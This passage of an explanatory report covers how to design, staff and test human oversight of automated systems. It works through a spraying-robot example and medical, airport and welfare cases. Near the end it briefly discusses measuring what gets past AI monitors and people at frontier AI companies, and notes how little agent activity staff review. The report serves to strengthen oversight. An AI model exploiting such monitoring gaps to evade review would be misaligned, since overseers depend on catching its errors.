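5. How many decisions are there? Multiply the number by the minutes each one needs, and compare the result with the reviewers' working hours.

Ghanem considers reversibility the most important criterion because it limits an error to a recoverable loss. Under Ghanem's rule, a machine may act with no one watching only if its actions are easy to undo and do little harm, an independent check exists, and attackers can't easily influence what it does. If one of these conditions fails, the machine may act within limits, provided a person can veto its actions and a sample of them is checked afterwards. If no independent check exists and the stakes are high, the machine may only advise.

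Even a competent person can miss an error if they are shown the wrong information. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) notes that a user who approves a high-level plan can't catch a low-level error in how the system carries it out. For example, a farmer who approves "spray the north field tonight" can't tell from that plan that the software has entered the dose in the wrong unit.

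Approval gives people the firmest control over a single decision, and it is safe when doing nothing is safe. It is a bad choice for sprinklers that protect fruit blossom from frost, because the blossom freezes while the system waits for an answer. People also have to spend time on every case, including the many that are fine. A veto lets work continue unless someone objects, so people can concentrate on doubtful cases. But it works only if someone is watching, and people are poor at watching for long periods when little happens.

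Later review gives people time to think and shows them patterns, but it comes too late for anyone harmed by the first mistakes. Limits set in advance work at any speed and at any hour, but only against problems that people foresaw or have since learned about. Most systems need a mixture. The frost sprinklers could start automatically below a set temperature, let the farmer turn them off, and keep a record for the farmer to check in the morning.

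### When the reviewers run out of time

Suppose a contractor runs spraying robots on many farms. Whenever a robot finds a patch of weeds, it sends a photograph, a map and the wind reading to a control room and waits for approval. The robots send 2,400 requests a day, and a proper review takes three minutes, which adds up to 120 hours of work a day. If each person spends 7.5 hours a day reviewing, the contractor needs 16 reviewers.

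The contractor has four. They can provide 30 hours, which leaves 45 seconds for each request. On paper, a person still approves every patch.

*Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026) gives the condition for real review as V × L ≤ C, where V is the number of outputs, L is the time each one needs and C is the reviewers' time. The control room has a quarter of the time it needs, so either three-quarters of the requests get no review or all of them get a hasty one.

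The formula is a hypothesis about institutions that Naito hasn't calibrated, but there is evidence that people review less well when they have less time. In *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?* (2017), Frakes and Wasserman followed patent examiners through promotions that reduced their time for each application. After a promotion, examiners scrutinised applications less and granted more of them, and the additional patents were of below-average quality. Each promotion cut review time by only 10 to 15 per cent, compared with 75 per cent in the control room.

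*Queue & AI* (2026) models how a queue can make reviewers hurry even when nobody orders them to. Every minute spent checking one output delays all the others behind it, so as the queue grows, each check causes more delay and reviewers let more outputs through unchecked. In the model, they check more when a missed error would do more harm or when checking works well.

Hasty review can also make the system look better than it is. Suppose 2 per cent of the requests are wrong, which is 48 a day. If reviewers spend three minutes on each request and catch 80 per cent of the errors, they report about 38 and miss 10. If they spend 45 seconds and catch 30 per cent, they report about 14 and miss 34. A contractor who counts only reported errors would wrongly conclude that the robots had improved.

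### Redesigning the arrangement

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, a report for the Australian government (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), recommends setting a maximum workload for each reviewer. When requests exceed that limit, the organisation has to slow the system down, pause less important work or add reviewers. The report also suggests sending people only the actions that need their attention, such as irreversible, unfamiliar or high-impact ones.

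The contractor can apply this by sorting the requests. Spraying can never be undone, but a mistake in the middle of a field usually kills only a few crop plants, while one beside a neighbour's vegetables could ruin a harvest. Reviewers can tell a weed from a seedling in a photograph, but they can't see whether the wind will carry spray onto the vegetables.

| Kind of request | Per day | New arrangement | Reviewer time |
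|---|---|---|---|
| Common weeds far from any boundary, with both wind sensors reading low | 1,900 | The robot sprays without asking, and reviewers check a random 100 afterwards for 3 minutes each | 5 hours |
| Patches near a neighbour's crops, or plants the robot can't identify | 200 | A reviewer approves each one, with 6 minutes to do it | 20 hours |
| Too much wind, or wind sensors that disagree | 300 | The robot doesn't spray, and nobody in the control room can override this | None |

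This takes 25 of the 30 hours. The other five are for revising the limits and stopping robots that go wrong. People now spend eight times as long as before on the riskiest requests, although they see far fewer requests in total.

The drawback is that most patches get no human check. The random sample can't prevent a particular mistake, but it can show that something is wrong. If 1 per cent of the 1,900 unapproved sprayings are mistakes, a daily random sample of 100 has about a 64 per cent chance of including at least one on any given day, and a more than 99 per cent chance over five days. Reviewers still have to recognise the mistake when they see it. Ghanem argues that checking a sample within well-chosen limits catches more errors than approving everything in a hurry. This is plausible, but it depends on someone using the results to fix the cause of the errors, because a sample of 100 catches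 few by itself.

Reviewers can also have enough time over a whole day but too little at busy times. If half of the 200 risky requests arrive in two calm hours after dawn, they need ten hours of review, and four people can provide only eight. Some robots will have to wait, and the contractor should tell farmers this in advance. Otherwise the reviewers will be under pressure to go back to spending 45 seconds on each request.

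Hiring more people helps only for a while if the work keeps growing. Naito calculates that when the load grows by 30 per cent a year, doubling the number of reviewers once delays the shortage by only 2.6 years. Naito is mainly concerned with places like patent offices, where anyone may submit work and AI makes submitting easier. A simpler remedy for the contractor is to take on only as many farms as the control room can handle.

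The limits will need adjusting as the robots and fields change. Cheng and Cheng (2026), in *A Decoupled Human-in-the-Loop System for Controlled Autonomy in Agentic Workflows*, suggest basing the adjustments on reviewers' decisions. If reviewers keep approving the same kind of action, it may be safe to automate, and if they often overrule it, the system may need tighter limits. But reviewers who have stopped reading the requests also approve everything. The contractor should therefore slip in some requests it knows are wrong, and see whether anyone refuses them, before it lets the robots treat another kind of patch without asking.

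## Equipping overseers to notice errors and correct them

The contractor's reviewers now have six minutes for each risky request, but that time is wasted if the photograph is too blurred to show the plant or the reviewer assumes the robot is right. According to Gaube and colleagues, monitoring works only if the relevant information is available and people notice it and interpret it correctly. They add that intervention requires somebody who is able to act and an action that is feasible at that moment. If any of these conditions isn't met, a mistake can get through.

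### Information that one reviewer can't see

People monitor badly when the signs of trouble are hidden, late, scattered across several systems or visible only across many cases.

Hundreds of US hospitals used the Epic Sepsis Model, software that warns of a life-threatening reaction to infection, before anyone evaluated it independently. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in medical diagnosis, reports that when researchers checked the model against 38,455 hospital stays, it missed two-thirds of sepsis cases, and about 88 per cent of its alerts were false alarms. Doctors using the model had not recognised how poor it was, because each alert concerned a single patient.

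Somebody therefore has to look at the totals across many cases, preferably before the system affects anyone. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* describes how researchers ran Google's mammography AI at 12 British screening sites without letting it influence patients' care. They found that the new data differed from the old and that the system's threshold needed adjusting, which a radiologist reading one mammogram at a time could hardly have discovered.

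The contractor could compare the share of plants that the robots classify as weeds in each field with last week's share. A sudden jump might mean more weeds or a dirty lens, and both possibilities are worth checking.

### Physicians and a failing AI

Even people who have the information may not notice that an AI is getting worse. In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) tested this with 30 physicians and 18 final-year medical students. Each participant classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal, with advice from an AI. The researchers told participants that the AI had been 96 per cent accurate in validation, but had edited its advice so that it was right in nine of the first ten cases, six of the next ten, five of the ten after that and none of the last ten. In the last ten,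 they also paired each sound with a picture of a different recording, as an extra sign that something was wrong.

The physicians' accuracy fell with the AI's, from 81 per cent in the first ten cases to 58 per cent in the last ten. At the start, they did worse than the AI alone. Later they did better than the failing AI, but worse than physicians judging the same sounds without it. Only six of the 48 reported afterwards that the AI had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly about changes in the system, the number rose to 18.

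Half the physicians had to give their own answer before they saw the AI's, and could then revise it. This technique, called cognitive forcing, should make people examine the evidence before a machine's answer can influence them. The EDPS suggests it for tasks that aren't urgent, but here the two groups performed about equally well overall. The technique should have helped most in the last ten cases, when the AI was always wrong, but those who judged first got 52 per cent right, about what guessing would achieve, while those who saw the AI's advice first got 65 per cent. With 24 people in each group and large differences between individuals, this is weak evidence that judging first does harm.

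Physicians who judged before seeing the AI's answer were about as accurate in their first answers at the end as at the beginning, even with the mismatched pictures. This suggests that they could still hear a heart murmur but gave up correct answers after the AI disagreed. Their confidence in their own judgment also fell sooner than their trust in the AI. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the advertised accuracy of 96 per cent led physicians to doubt themselves instead of the AI.

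Real oversight could be easier or harder than in this study. An AI seldom goes from 90 per cent accuracy to zero within 40 cases, and a physician in a clinic can examine the patient. But participants could replay each recording as often as they liked, which a busy clinic might not allow, and a real fault might be much subtler.

### Automation bias

These physicians' behaviour fits automation bias, which researchers first described in aviation. In a 2023 experiment that Sánchez reviews, Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms, with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms that inexperienced radiologists rated correctly fell from 80 to 20 per cent. Experience gave some protection, but the share still fell from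 82 to 46 per cent among very experienced radiologists.

The AI in this experiment made far more errors than one in clinical use would, and no patient's health depended on the ratings. The experiment is therefore good evidence that experts can be misled, but it can't tell us how often they are misled in a hospital.

The absence of a warning can also mislead people. In a small eye-tracking study, ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. For cancers the AI had missed, their median detection rate fell from 71 per cent without AI to 39 per cent with it. The green dots on the farmer's map can mislead in the same way.

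The bias also affects how people treat human advice. In another experiment Sánchez describes, the same wrong advice reduced physicians' accuracy about as much when they thought it came from a human expert. People can also give advice too little weight, which is why AI predictions failed to improve radiologists' average performance in a study that *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) summarises. Simply telling overseers to be more sceptical could therefore make them reject more good advice, so they need help to tell when the AI is wrong.

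### When people and AI do better together

Wilson and colleagues and Li and colleagues both cite a 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone. It combined 370 results, mostly for older kinds of AI, and expressed each as Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by how much individual scores vary. A positive g means that people and AI together did better than whatever they were compared with.

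| Comparison | Hedges' g |
|---|---|
| People with AI, compared with people alone | +0.64 |
| People with AI, compared with the better of the two alone | −0.23 |
| The same, where people alone were better than the AI | +0.46 |
| The same, where the AI alone was better than people | −0.54 |

People did better with AI's help, but when the AI was better than they were, the two together did worse than the AI alone. *Confirmation bias* (2025) reports losses in tasks where people made decisions and gains in tasks that involved creating content. Taken alone, the experiments from 2022 and 2023 showed no overall effect, which left open whether the problem was disappearing.

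*AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) used AI agents to find and analyse experiments with generative AI, and obtained 1,955 results from 420 papers. People with AI again did better than people alone (+0.53) but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (−0.35), though only 171 results allowed the second comparison. People with AI did better where they divided the work, for example by handling different parts of a task. This finding is exploratory, and the experiments vary so much that the average is a poor guide to any particular job.

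These averages are only indirect evidence about oversight, because the typical participant used AI advice to decide individual cases and wasn't monitoring a system for failures. Still, they support the worry that an overseer can make a good system worse.

### Why the Swedish radiologists did better

The largest trial in this field had a much more encouraging result. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports on 105,934 Swedish women randomly assigned either to standard breast screening, in which two radiologists read every mammogram, or to screening in which radiologists worked with AI.

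Screening with AI detected 80.5 per cent of cancers, compared with 73.8 per cent without it. Both correctly cleared 98.5 per cent of women who didn't have cancer. Slightly fewer women in the AI group developed a cancer between screenings (1.55 per 1,000, against 1.76), but chance could explain that difference. Sánchez notes that radiologists' reading workload also fell by 44 per cent.

The Swedish trial's results differ from those of the meta-analyses partly because the studies made different comparisons. The trial compared radiologists who had AI with radiologists who didn't, and the meta-analyses also found a benefit on that comparison. The trial had no group whose mammograms were read by AI alone, so it can't show whether the radiologists did better than AI would have on its own.

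How they divided the work probably mattered too. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* explains that the AI scored each examination from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The women most likely to have cancer therefore got more human attention, and a radiologist still looked at every mammogram.

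The AI also helped radiologists find suspicious areas, which they could check by looking at the image. Sánchez contrasts this with a trial in which 50 physicians worked on difficult written cases, some with access to the language model GPT-4. Those with the model scored 76 per cent and those without it 74 per cent, a difference that could be chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92 per cent. Sánchez hypothesises that checking a proposed diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as making one, so physicians may not have known when to accept the model's answer. Neither trial tested this, but it fits Bainbridge's point about checking a machine that decides better than its overseer.

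The AI in the Swedish trial worked, and nobody lowered its reliability in steps to see whether the radiologists would notice. The trial is strong evidence that a good system can help experts, but not that those experts would protect patients if the system failed. The heart-sound and eye-tracking studies are more relevant to that question, although they are small and artificial.

*AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes another Swedish study, ScreenTrustCAD, in which two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI's result. The AI acted as a third reader, and if its score was high enough, the case went to a meeting for discussion even if neither radiologist had flagged it. This resembles judging first, except that disagreement brought more people into the decision, whereas a physician in the heart-sound experiment who disagreed with the AI had to settle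 the matter alone and could quietly give in.

The contractor could copy this for patches beside a neighbour's crops. A reviewer would identify the plant from an unlabelled photograph. If the robot's answer differed, the request would go to a second reviewer, who would see neither answer at first. This takes more time, so it suits the 200 risky requests better than the 1,900 routine ones.

### Explanations and confidence displays

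An explanation meant to prevent misplaced trust in an AI can also make a wrong answer more convincing. The EDPS cites a 2021 experiment in which 220 clinicians chose antidepressants for patients described in short case notes. When the AI's recommendation was wrong and came with a limited but easily understood explanation, the clinicians chose less accurately.

Many explanations are also less informative than they look. Software often generates them after the prediction, to approximate how the model reached it. Different methods can give contradictory explanations of the same prediction, and a small change in the input can change the explanation. A plausible explanation is therefore weak evidence that the prediction is right.

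Explanations seem to be more useful when people can find out whether the AI was correct. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2025) re-analysed the 74 papers behind the 2024 meta-analysis. When participants received explanations but never learned the right answers, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone (−0.31). When participants received both, the estimate was positive (+0.30), but the true effect could be zero. Only ten of the 74 studies gave participants the right answers, and none compared people who received them with people who didn't. The pattern could therefore have other causes, but it is plausible, because someone who sees both the AI's reasons and the outcome can learn which reasons to believe.

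A weed robot could usefully explain a decision by outlining the leaf it recognised and showing a picture of the weed it matched the leaf to, so that the reviewer can compare the two. A statement that the robot "considered leaf shape, colour and growth stage" would give the reviewer nothing to check.

Confidence displays have a similar weakness. The EDPS recommends them so that overseers know where to look more closely, but the 2024 meta-analysis found no sign that showing the AI's confidence led people and AI together to outperform the better of the two alone. A confidence figure is useful only if it is accurate. Of a hundred plants that a robot identifies as weeds with 90 per cent confidence, about 90 should be weeds. The contractor can check this by sending someone into the fields, and should repeat the check when the crop or season changes. Even if the figure is accurate for weeds, it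 doesn't show whether the robot's wind readings are right. A robot whose wind sensor is stuck on a low reading would report calm conditions with complete confidence, even in a strong wind.

### Training on failures

General education about AI may not protect people from a particular wrong answer. In a trial that Sánchez reviews, 44 physicians had completed 20 hours of training in AI literacy. Half then received language model suggestions with serious errors in three of six cases, and they reasoned less accurately than those who received unaltered suggestions. Because all the physicians were trained, we can't know from this trial whether untrained physicians would have done worse. But the result shows that employers can't treat training in AI literacy as proof that someone will catch errors.

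Practice with a system's actual failures is more promising. The EDPS cites research in which people who encountered failures during training showed less automation bias. It recommends showing overseers cases in which the system was wrong and teaching them how to respond to the most common errors. Overseers should also know which kind of mistake matters more. When reviewing requests for work beside a neighbour's vegetables, they should worry most about wrongly approving one, since refusing a good request only leaves a few more weeds.

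Overseers need to find out whether their judgments were right, and soon enough to learn from them. Some airports insert fake weapons into X-ray images of luggage at unpredictable moments and immediately tell screeners whether they caught them. This gives screeners practice with a threat they might otherwise never see, and a reason to stay alert. Feedback is slower on farms. Herbicide takes days to kill a plant, and a reviewer may never learn whether it was a weed. The contractor could have an agronomist walk the field each day, identify a few of the plants the reviewers judged, and tell them that afternoon who was right.

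### Loss of skill

People can check a machine only while they still know how to judge its work, and Bainbridge warned that this skill fades without use. A 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues, which Sánchez describes, found possible signs of this among doctors who perform colonoscopies. Four Polish centres had introduced an AI that marks possible growths on the screen. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after, covering 1,443 examinations by 19 experienced doctors. The share in which the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, fell from 28.4 to 22.4 per cent.

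The study wasn't randomised, so a change in patients or seasons could explain some of the fall. A later Norwegian trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. It measured how often the doctors detected a growth of at least five millimetres, and found no lasting loss.

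| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Only the inexperienced doctors' improvement while using AI was statistically significant. Some of them performed few examinations in the last period, so the trial could have missed a modest change in their skill.

The two studies may not conflict. The Polish doctors were still using AI in other examinations when they worked without it, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect may fade once the AI is gone. If so, the Polish doctors may have got used to waiting for a prompt, rather than forgotten how to recognise a growth. That would be reassuring about their long-term skill, but the effect could still weaken oversight when an AI suddenly fails, because the overseer, like the Polish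 doctors, would have been relying on it until recently.

AI may also help people learn. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) found that trainees who learned with AI later did better when working independently, but the study included only six doctors. The contractor should therefore not withhold the robots' labels from new reviewers altogether. It would be safer to let them learn with the labels and have everyone identify some plants without the labels each week.

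### Attention, rotation and workload

Skilled people still miss things when they are bored or rushed. Since attention to a quiet display fades within about half an hour, people in a control room can alternate between watching the robots and more active work, such as reviewing requests or speaking to farmers. Short tasks can also break the monotony, and the EDPS suggests simulated faults and quick questions about what the system is doing, which also show whether the person has been paying attention.

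Rotation over months, by contrast, is meant to keep overseers independent. Laux's proposal for institutionalised distrust includes limited terms for supervisors, because those who stay too long may come to share the interests of the company they check. A reviewer who has worked with the same robot manufacturer for five years may be slow to report that its latest update is poor. But moving people too often wastes what they have learned about the system's faults. The reasons for both kinds of rotation are plausible, but there is less direct evidence for them than for the effects of bad advice.

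A workload limit is useful only if the organisation's targets are consistent with it. Gaube and colleagues warn that productivity targets can reward people for accepting AI outputs quickly. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2016 to 2019, software compared welfare recipients' reported income with tax data and generated debt notices. Employees were formally responsible for checking the notices, but many sent them out without a proper review, partly because their targets rewarded volume over accuracy. If the contractor gives reviewers six minutes for each risky request but pays a bonus for finishing in two, the bonus encourages them to use only two.

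### Being able to act

An overseer who notices an error still needs the permission, skill and willingness to correct it. Between 2014 and 2019, Polish job centres used an algorithm that sorted unemployed people into three groups that received different levels of support. Advisers could officially override it, but they had heavy workloads, little training and no clear guidance on when to do so. Some managers also discouraged or prohibited overrides because they feared scrutiny from their superiors.

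Even overseers who are free to act may not want to protect the people at risk. The EDPS describes a study by the European Commission's research centre with 1,400 professionals in recruitment and lending. Some received recommendations from an AI designed to reduce bias, and others from one that wasn't. They were no more inclined to follow the fair recommendations than the unfair ones, and tended to put their company's interests ahead of fairness. Better information wouldn't have solved this, so an employer that wants its overseers to protect applicants has to make that part of their job and protect them when they make unpopular decisions.

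Correcting an error also has to be feasible, which depends on how much time, effort and money it takes, and on what happens if the overseer is wrong. Boeing's 737 MAX aircraft had software that could push the nose down unexpectedly. Pilots had too little information and training about it, and struggled to override it in an emergency. Two of the aircraft crashed, in 2018 and 2019.

On the farm, the farmer's app can only stop all four tractors at once, so stopping them over a vague worry about one sprayer could lose a night's work on every field. Many farmers would wait for stronger evidence. A button that pauses one sprayer for ten minutes would let the farmer act on a suspicion without losing much work, and use the time to check the wind. The contractor can similarly let its reviewers postpone a single patch without giving a reason.

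### Twelve assumptions to check

The EDPS lists 12 mistaken assumptions about human oversight. The list is useful before a system starts, because each assumption is easy to make without noticing and most can be checked cheaply. For the contractor's control room, the checks might look like this:

| Mistaken assumption | What the contractor can check |
|---|---|
| The system will meet only the conditions its designers expected. | What do the robots do in fog, at dusk or in an unfamiliar crop? |
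| It will hand unusual cases to a person. | Does a robot stop when someone puts an unknown plant in front of it? |
| Automation doesn't influence people's judgment. | Do reviewers answer differently when they can't see the robot's label? |
| A decision isn't automated if a person supervises it. | If reviewers accept almost everything, are there safeguards that would work without them? |
| Overseers have the authority to decide. | What happened to the last reviewer who stopped a robot? |
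| People and machines work better together. | Has anyone compared the reviewers, the robots and the two combined? |
| Overseers have a working way to override the system. | How long after someone presses "stop" does the nozzle close? |
| Explanations improve oversight. | Can a reviewer check the explanation against the photograph? |
| Oversight can make up for a poor system. | Would the robots be safe enough if reviewers missed half the errors? |
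| Overseers know what to do. | Can each reviewer say what to do when two wind sensors disagree? |
| They are able to do it. | Are they rested, and do they have enough time at the busiest hour? |
| They want to reduce the risk. | Does anyone earn more by approving faster? |

The contractor should repeat these checks whenever the robots receive an update, the crop changes or experienced reviewers leave, because a control room that passed before the change may no longer pass.

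## Testing whether the oversight works

The contractor's reviewers may still approve bad requests even if they are rested, well trained and free to refuse, so the contractor has to measure what they catch. Gaube and colleagues treat monitoring as signal detection, in which an overseer can err by missing a real problem or by flagging a harmless one. A test has to count both errors, because a reviewer who rejected every request would never miss a bad one.

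### When review reduces errors

Whether review helps depends on three rates. The AI's error rate, p, is the share of its outputs that are wrong. The overseer's hit rate, h, is the share of those errors the overseer corrects. The false alarm rate, f, is the share of correct outputs the overseer overturns.

A share p of all outputs is wrong, and the overseer misses a share 1 − h of these, which leaves p(1 − h). The remaining share, 1 − p, is right, but the overseer spoils a share f of it, which adds (1 − p)f. The error rate after review is therefore:

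p(1 − h) + (1 − p)f

Without review, the error rate would be p. Review lowers that rate only if the overseer corrects more errors than they create, which means ph must be greater than (1 − p)f.

The control room reviews 200 risky requests a day, or 1,000 in five days. Suppose the robots are wrong in 2 per cent of them and the reviewers catch half of those errors.

| False alarm rate | Bad requests approved | Good requests refused | Total errors |
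|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| 5% | 10 | 49 | 59 |
| About 1% | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| 0.5% | 10 | 5 | 15 |

The break-even false alarm rate is ph / (1 − p), or about 1 per cent here. If the robots were wrong only once in 500 requests and the hit rate stayed the same, the break-even rate would fall to about 0.1 per cent.

The formula counts every overturned error as corrected, which is right when the only choices are to spray or not to spray. But a doctor can replace one wrong diagnosis with another, so for diagnoses h should count only the errors that end up corrected.

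The contractor can't fix a high false alarm rate just by telling reviewers to refuse less often, because they would also catch fewer errors. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) uses a standard measure of how well someone tells good cases from bad ones, d′ = z(h) − z(f), where h is the hit rate, f is the false alarm rate, and z converts a rate into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations. A reviewer with a hit rate of 50 per cent and a false alarm rate of 5 per cent has a d′ of about 1.64. If that reviewer refuses less often and the false alarm rate falls to 0.5 per cent, with d′ unchanged, the hit rate falls to about 18 per cent. The 1,000 requests then end with about 21 errors, which is still worse than no review.

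To reach the last row of the table, the reviewer has to get better at telling weeds from crops, perhaps with sharper photographs or more practice. The calculation assumes that the evidence for good and bad requests follows two bell curves of equal width, so it is only a rough guide.

### Weighing the two kinds of error

An error count gives a ruined row of vegetables the same weight as a surviving patch of weeds. Suppose a wrongly approved request costs €200 on average and a wrongly refused one costs €10. Without review, 20 bad requests get through and cost €4,000. With the worst reviewers in the table, ten get through and cost €2,000, and 49 unnecessary refusals cost €490. Review nearly triples the number of errors but lowers their total cost by €1,510.

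In general, review reduces the cost of errors if ph times the cost of a missed error exceeds (1 − p)f times the cost of a false alarm. With these costs, the break-even false alarm rate rises from 1 to about 20 per cent. But reviewing 1,000 requests for six minutes each takes 100 hours, so the contractor saves only about €15 per hour of review, which may not cover the reviewers' wages.

The result depends on who sets the costs. The neighbour may value the vegetables at more than the contractor's figure of €200, and some harms have no agreed price. The contractor should therefore agree on the costs with the people who bear the risk before the test, and check whether other reasonable values would change the conclusion.

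### Planting errors

The robots make about four mistakes a day in the risky requests, but nobody knows which requests are wrong. To measure what share of mistakes reviewers catch, the contractor can add known errors to the ordinary queue. The software must block any planted request that a reviewer approves, so that no robot acts on it. The queue should also contain requests that an agronomist has confirmed are right, so that the contractor can measure false alarms.

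A measured hit rate is an estimate, and its margin of error depends on how many errors the contractor plants. At the usual 95 per cent confidence level, the margin is about 1.96 × √(h(1 − h)/n), where h is the hit rate and n is the number of planted errors. For a hit rate near 50 per cent, a margin of 10 percentage points requires about 96 planted errors, or four a day for 24 working days. A margin of 5 points requires four times as many errors.

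Measuring the false alarm rate takes more cases because the rate is much smaller. Estimating a rate near 1 per cent to within half a percentage point takes about 1,500 confirmed good requests. Setting an upper limit takes fewer requests. If reviewers refuse none of 300 good requests, the contractor can be about 95 per cent confident that the true rate is below 1 per cent.

Airports have the most experience with this method. Their system, called threat image projection, inserts fake weapons into the X-ray images of 1 to 4 per cent of passengers' bags. In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analysed about 1.2 million of these tests, taken by 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. In nearly 1,200 covert tests with real prohibited items, screeners who did better on the fake weapons were also more likely to catch the real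 items. This is good evidence that planted errors can measure a real skill, even though screeners at another airport had judged about a third of such images unrealistic.

About 100 tests per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, meaning that 70 per cent of the variation in scores reflected real differences between people rather than chance. That is enough for a first indication, but for decisions that affect someone's job, Buser and colleagues cite recommendations of at least 0.8 and ideally more than 0.9. Reaching 0.9 would take nearly 400 tests per person, by the formula they used. The contractor's 96 planted errors, shared among four reviewers, can therefore measure the control room's overall performance but are too few to rank individual reviewers.

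The airport also recorded hits and misses but not false alarms, so a screener who flagged every bag would have had a perfect score. People are worse at spotting things that rarely appear, so planting many errors can make reviewers more alert. Their hit rate may fall if the contractor stops planting errors.

The planted errors also have to be difficult enough. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026) describes a test of AI reviewers that used 100 errors planted in ten psychology papers. The first set was so basic that the AI models caught every error, and making harder ones required deleting important information as well as inserting mistakes. The contractor could remove the wind reading from a request, or attach a clear photograph of the wrong field. It should report the hit rate for each kind of error separately, because a good score on misidentified plants doesn't show how often missing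 wind readings are caught.

Ghanem also recommends measuring how many planted faults reviewers catch without seeing the robot's label. If they catch 80 per cent without the label but only 50 per cent with it, the label is misleading them. If they catch 50 per cent either way, the problem is more likely to be their skill or the photograph.

Some errors never reach a reviewer. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) therefore proposes planting flaws across everything that AI agents do and measuring the share that gets past both AI monitors and people. It estimates that Anthropic's staff review less than 0.01 per cent of the company's agent activity. The contractor's reviewers check only 100 of the 1,900 patches that the robots spray without approval each day, so even perfect reviewers would find only about 5 per cent of errors planted among the 1,900.

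### Learning from real cases

Planted errors test only for mistakes that somebody thought of. To test for others, the contractor can have a second person review real requests. The EDPS distinguishes sequential checks, in which the second reviewer sees the first one's decision, from parallel checks, in which neither sees the other's. Only parallel checks are useful for measurement, because a reviewer who has seen the first decision may repeat it.

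Suppose the first reviewer finds 12 real errors in a batch and the second finds 10, with 6 found by both. The first reviewer caught 6 of the second's 10, which suggests a hit rate of about 60 per cent. The second caught 6 of the first's 12, or 50 per cent. These estimates are too high if both reviewers miss the same difficult cases, as they probably do. An agronomist also has to visit the patches where the reviewers disagreed, since a second opinion may be wrong, and should visit some where they agreed.

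Records of errors found after review help too. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes that AI companies record each defect's severity and whether they found it during review, after review but before use, or only once the product was in use. If the contractor's reviewers caught 14 errors last month and farmers reported another 21, the hit rate was at most 40 per cent, and lower if some errors were never found.

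### Why an override rate proves nothing by itself

Many organisations count how often reviewers overrule the system, because the software records it automatically. However, this override rate counts correct and mistaken refusals together. If the robots make 20 errors in 1,000 requests, two reviewers who each refuse 20 requests have the same override rate of 2 per cent. One might refuse exactly the 20 wrong requests and leave no errors. The other might refuse 20 good requests and approve all 20 wrong ones, leaving 40 errors.

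The same problem affects a finding the EDPS cites about VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence. An external audit found that police followed the system's recommendations in 95 per cent of cases, but that figure alone doesn't show that they deferred to it too much.

An override rate becomes informative when somebody has measured the AI's error rate separately. In Ghanem's view, a person who never overrides a machine that sometimes errs isn't reviewing it, but it takes enough cases to tell. With an error rate of 2 per cent, there is about a two-in-three chance that 20 requests contain no errors, so a reviewer who approves all 20 may have done nothing wrong.

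A log is more useful if it includes the reviewer's reasons. ICO's *Human review*, part of an audit guide, tells organisations to record each override and the reason for it, and to have a test plan that states the sample size, target accuracy and acceptable error. The contractor should also record reasons for a random sample of approvals, because otherwise agreeing with the robot is always less work than refusing.

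### Stop drills

A reviewer can notice an error and still be too slow to prevent harm. In a stop drill, an engineer fills a robot's tank with water, sends it across a marked boundary without warning the control room, and times the response. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* divides the delay into the time a monitor takes to raise a flag, the time before a person reviews it, and the time that person then takes to fix the problem.

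If these take 20, 180 and 40 seconds, a robot moving at 2 metres per second would cover 480 metres before it stopped. A faster stop button would hardly help, because most of the delay comes before anyone looks at the flag. The contractor could shorten the delay by making the robot stop automatically at the boundary. The contractor should also run some drills at night and at the busiest hour, when the delay is likely to be longest.

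The drill should continue after the robot has stopped. The ICO suggests having a fallback in case reviewers find a serious fault, and agreeing how long it must last while developers repair the system. If the contractor has nobody who can treat the fields in the meantime, reviewers will be under pressure to switch the robots back on.

### Writing down who does what

A failed test is hard to act on if nobody knows whose job it was to catch the error. Gaube and colleagues provide a template for documenting this, which they tried on hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. An organisation describes the task, then describes the oversight separately for real-time, systemic and compliance overseers, where relevant.

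| Part of the template | What to write down | The hiring example |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Its goals and risks, the AI and its known failures, the people who use it, and the organisation's rules | An AI transcribes recorded interviews and scores applicants from 0 to 100 per cent. Poor sound leads to worse transcripts, especially for people whose first language isn't English, and can lower their scores. |
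| Oversight | Its purpose and risks, the tools, the overseers' skills and authority, and who reports to whom | A hiring manager checks individual applicants, a technician checks results across groups, and compliance officers judge whether reported problems are unfair. |
| Process | What overseers monitor and how often, and how they assess risks, decide and intervene | A tool warns the manager about poor transcripts. The manager can ignore the score, and the technician or compliance officers can stop the scoring. |

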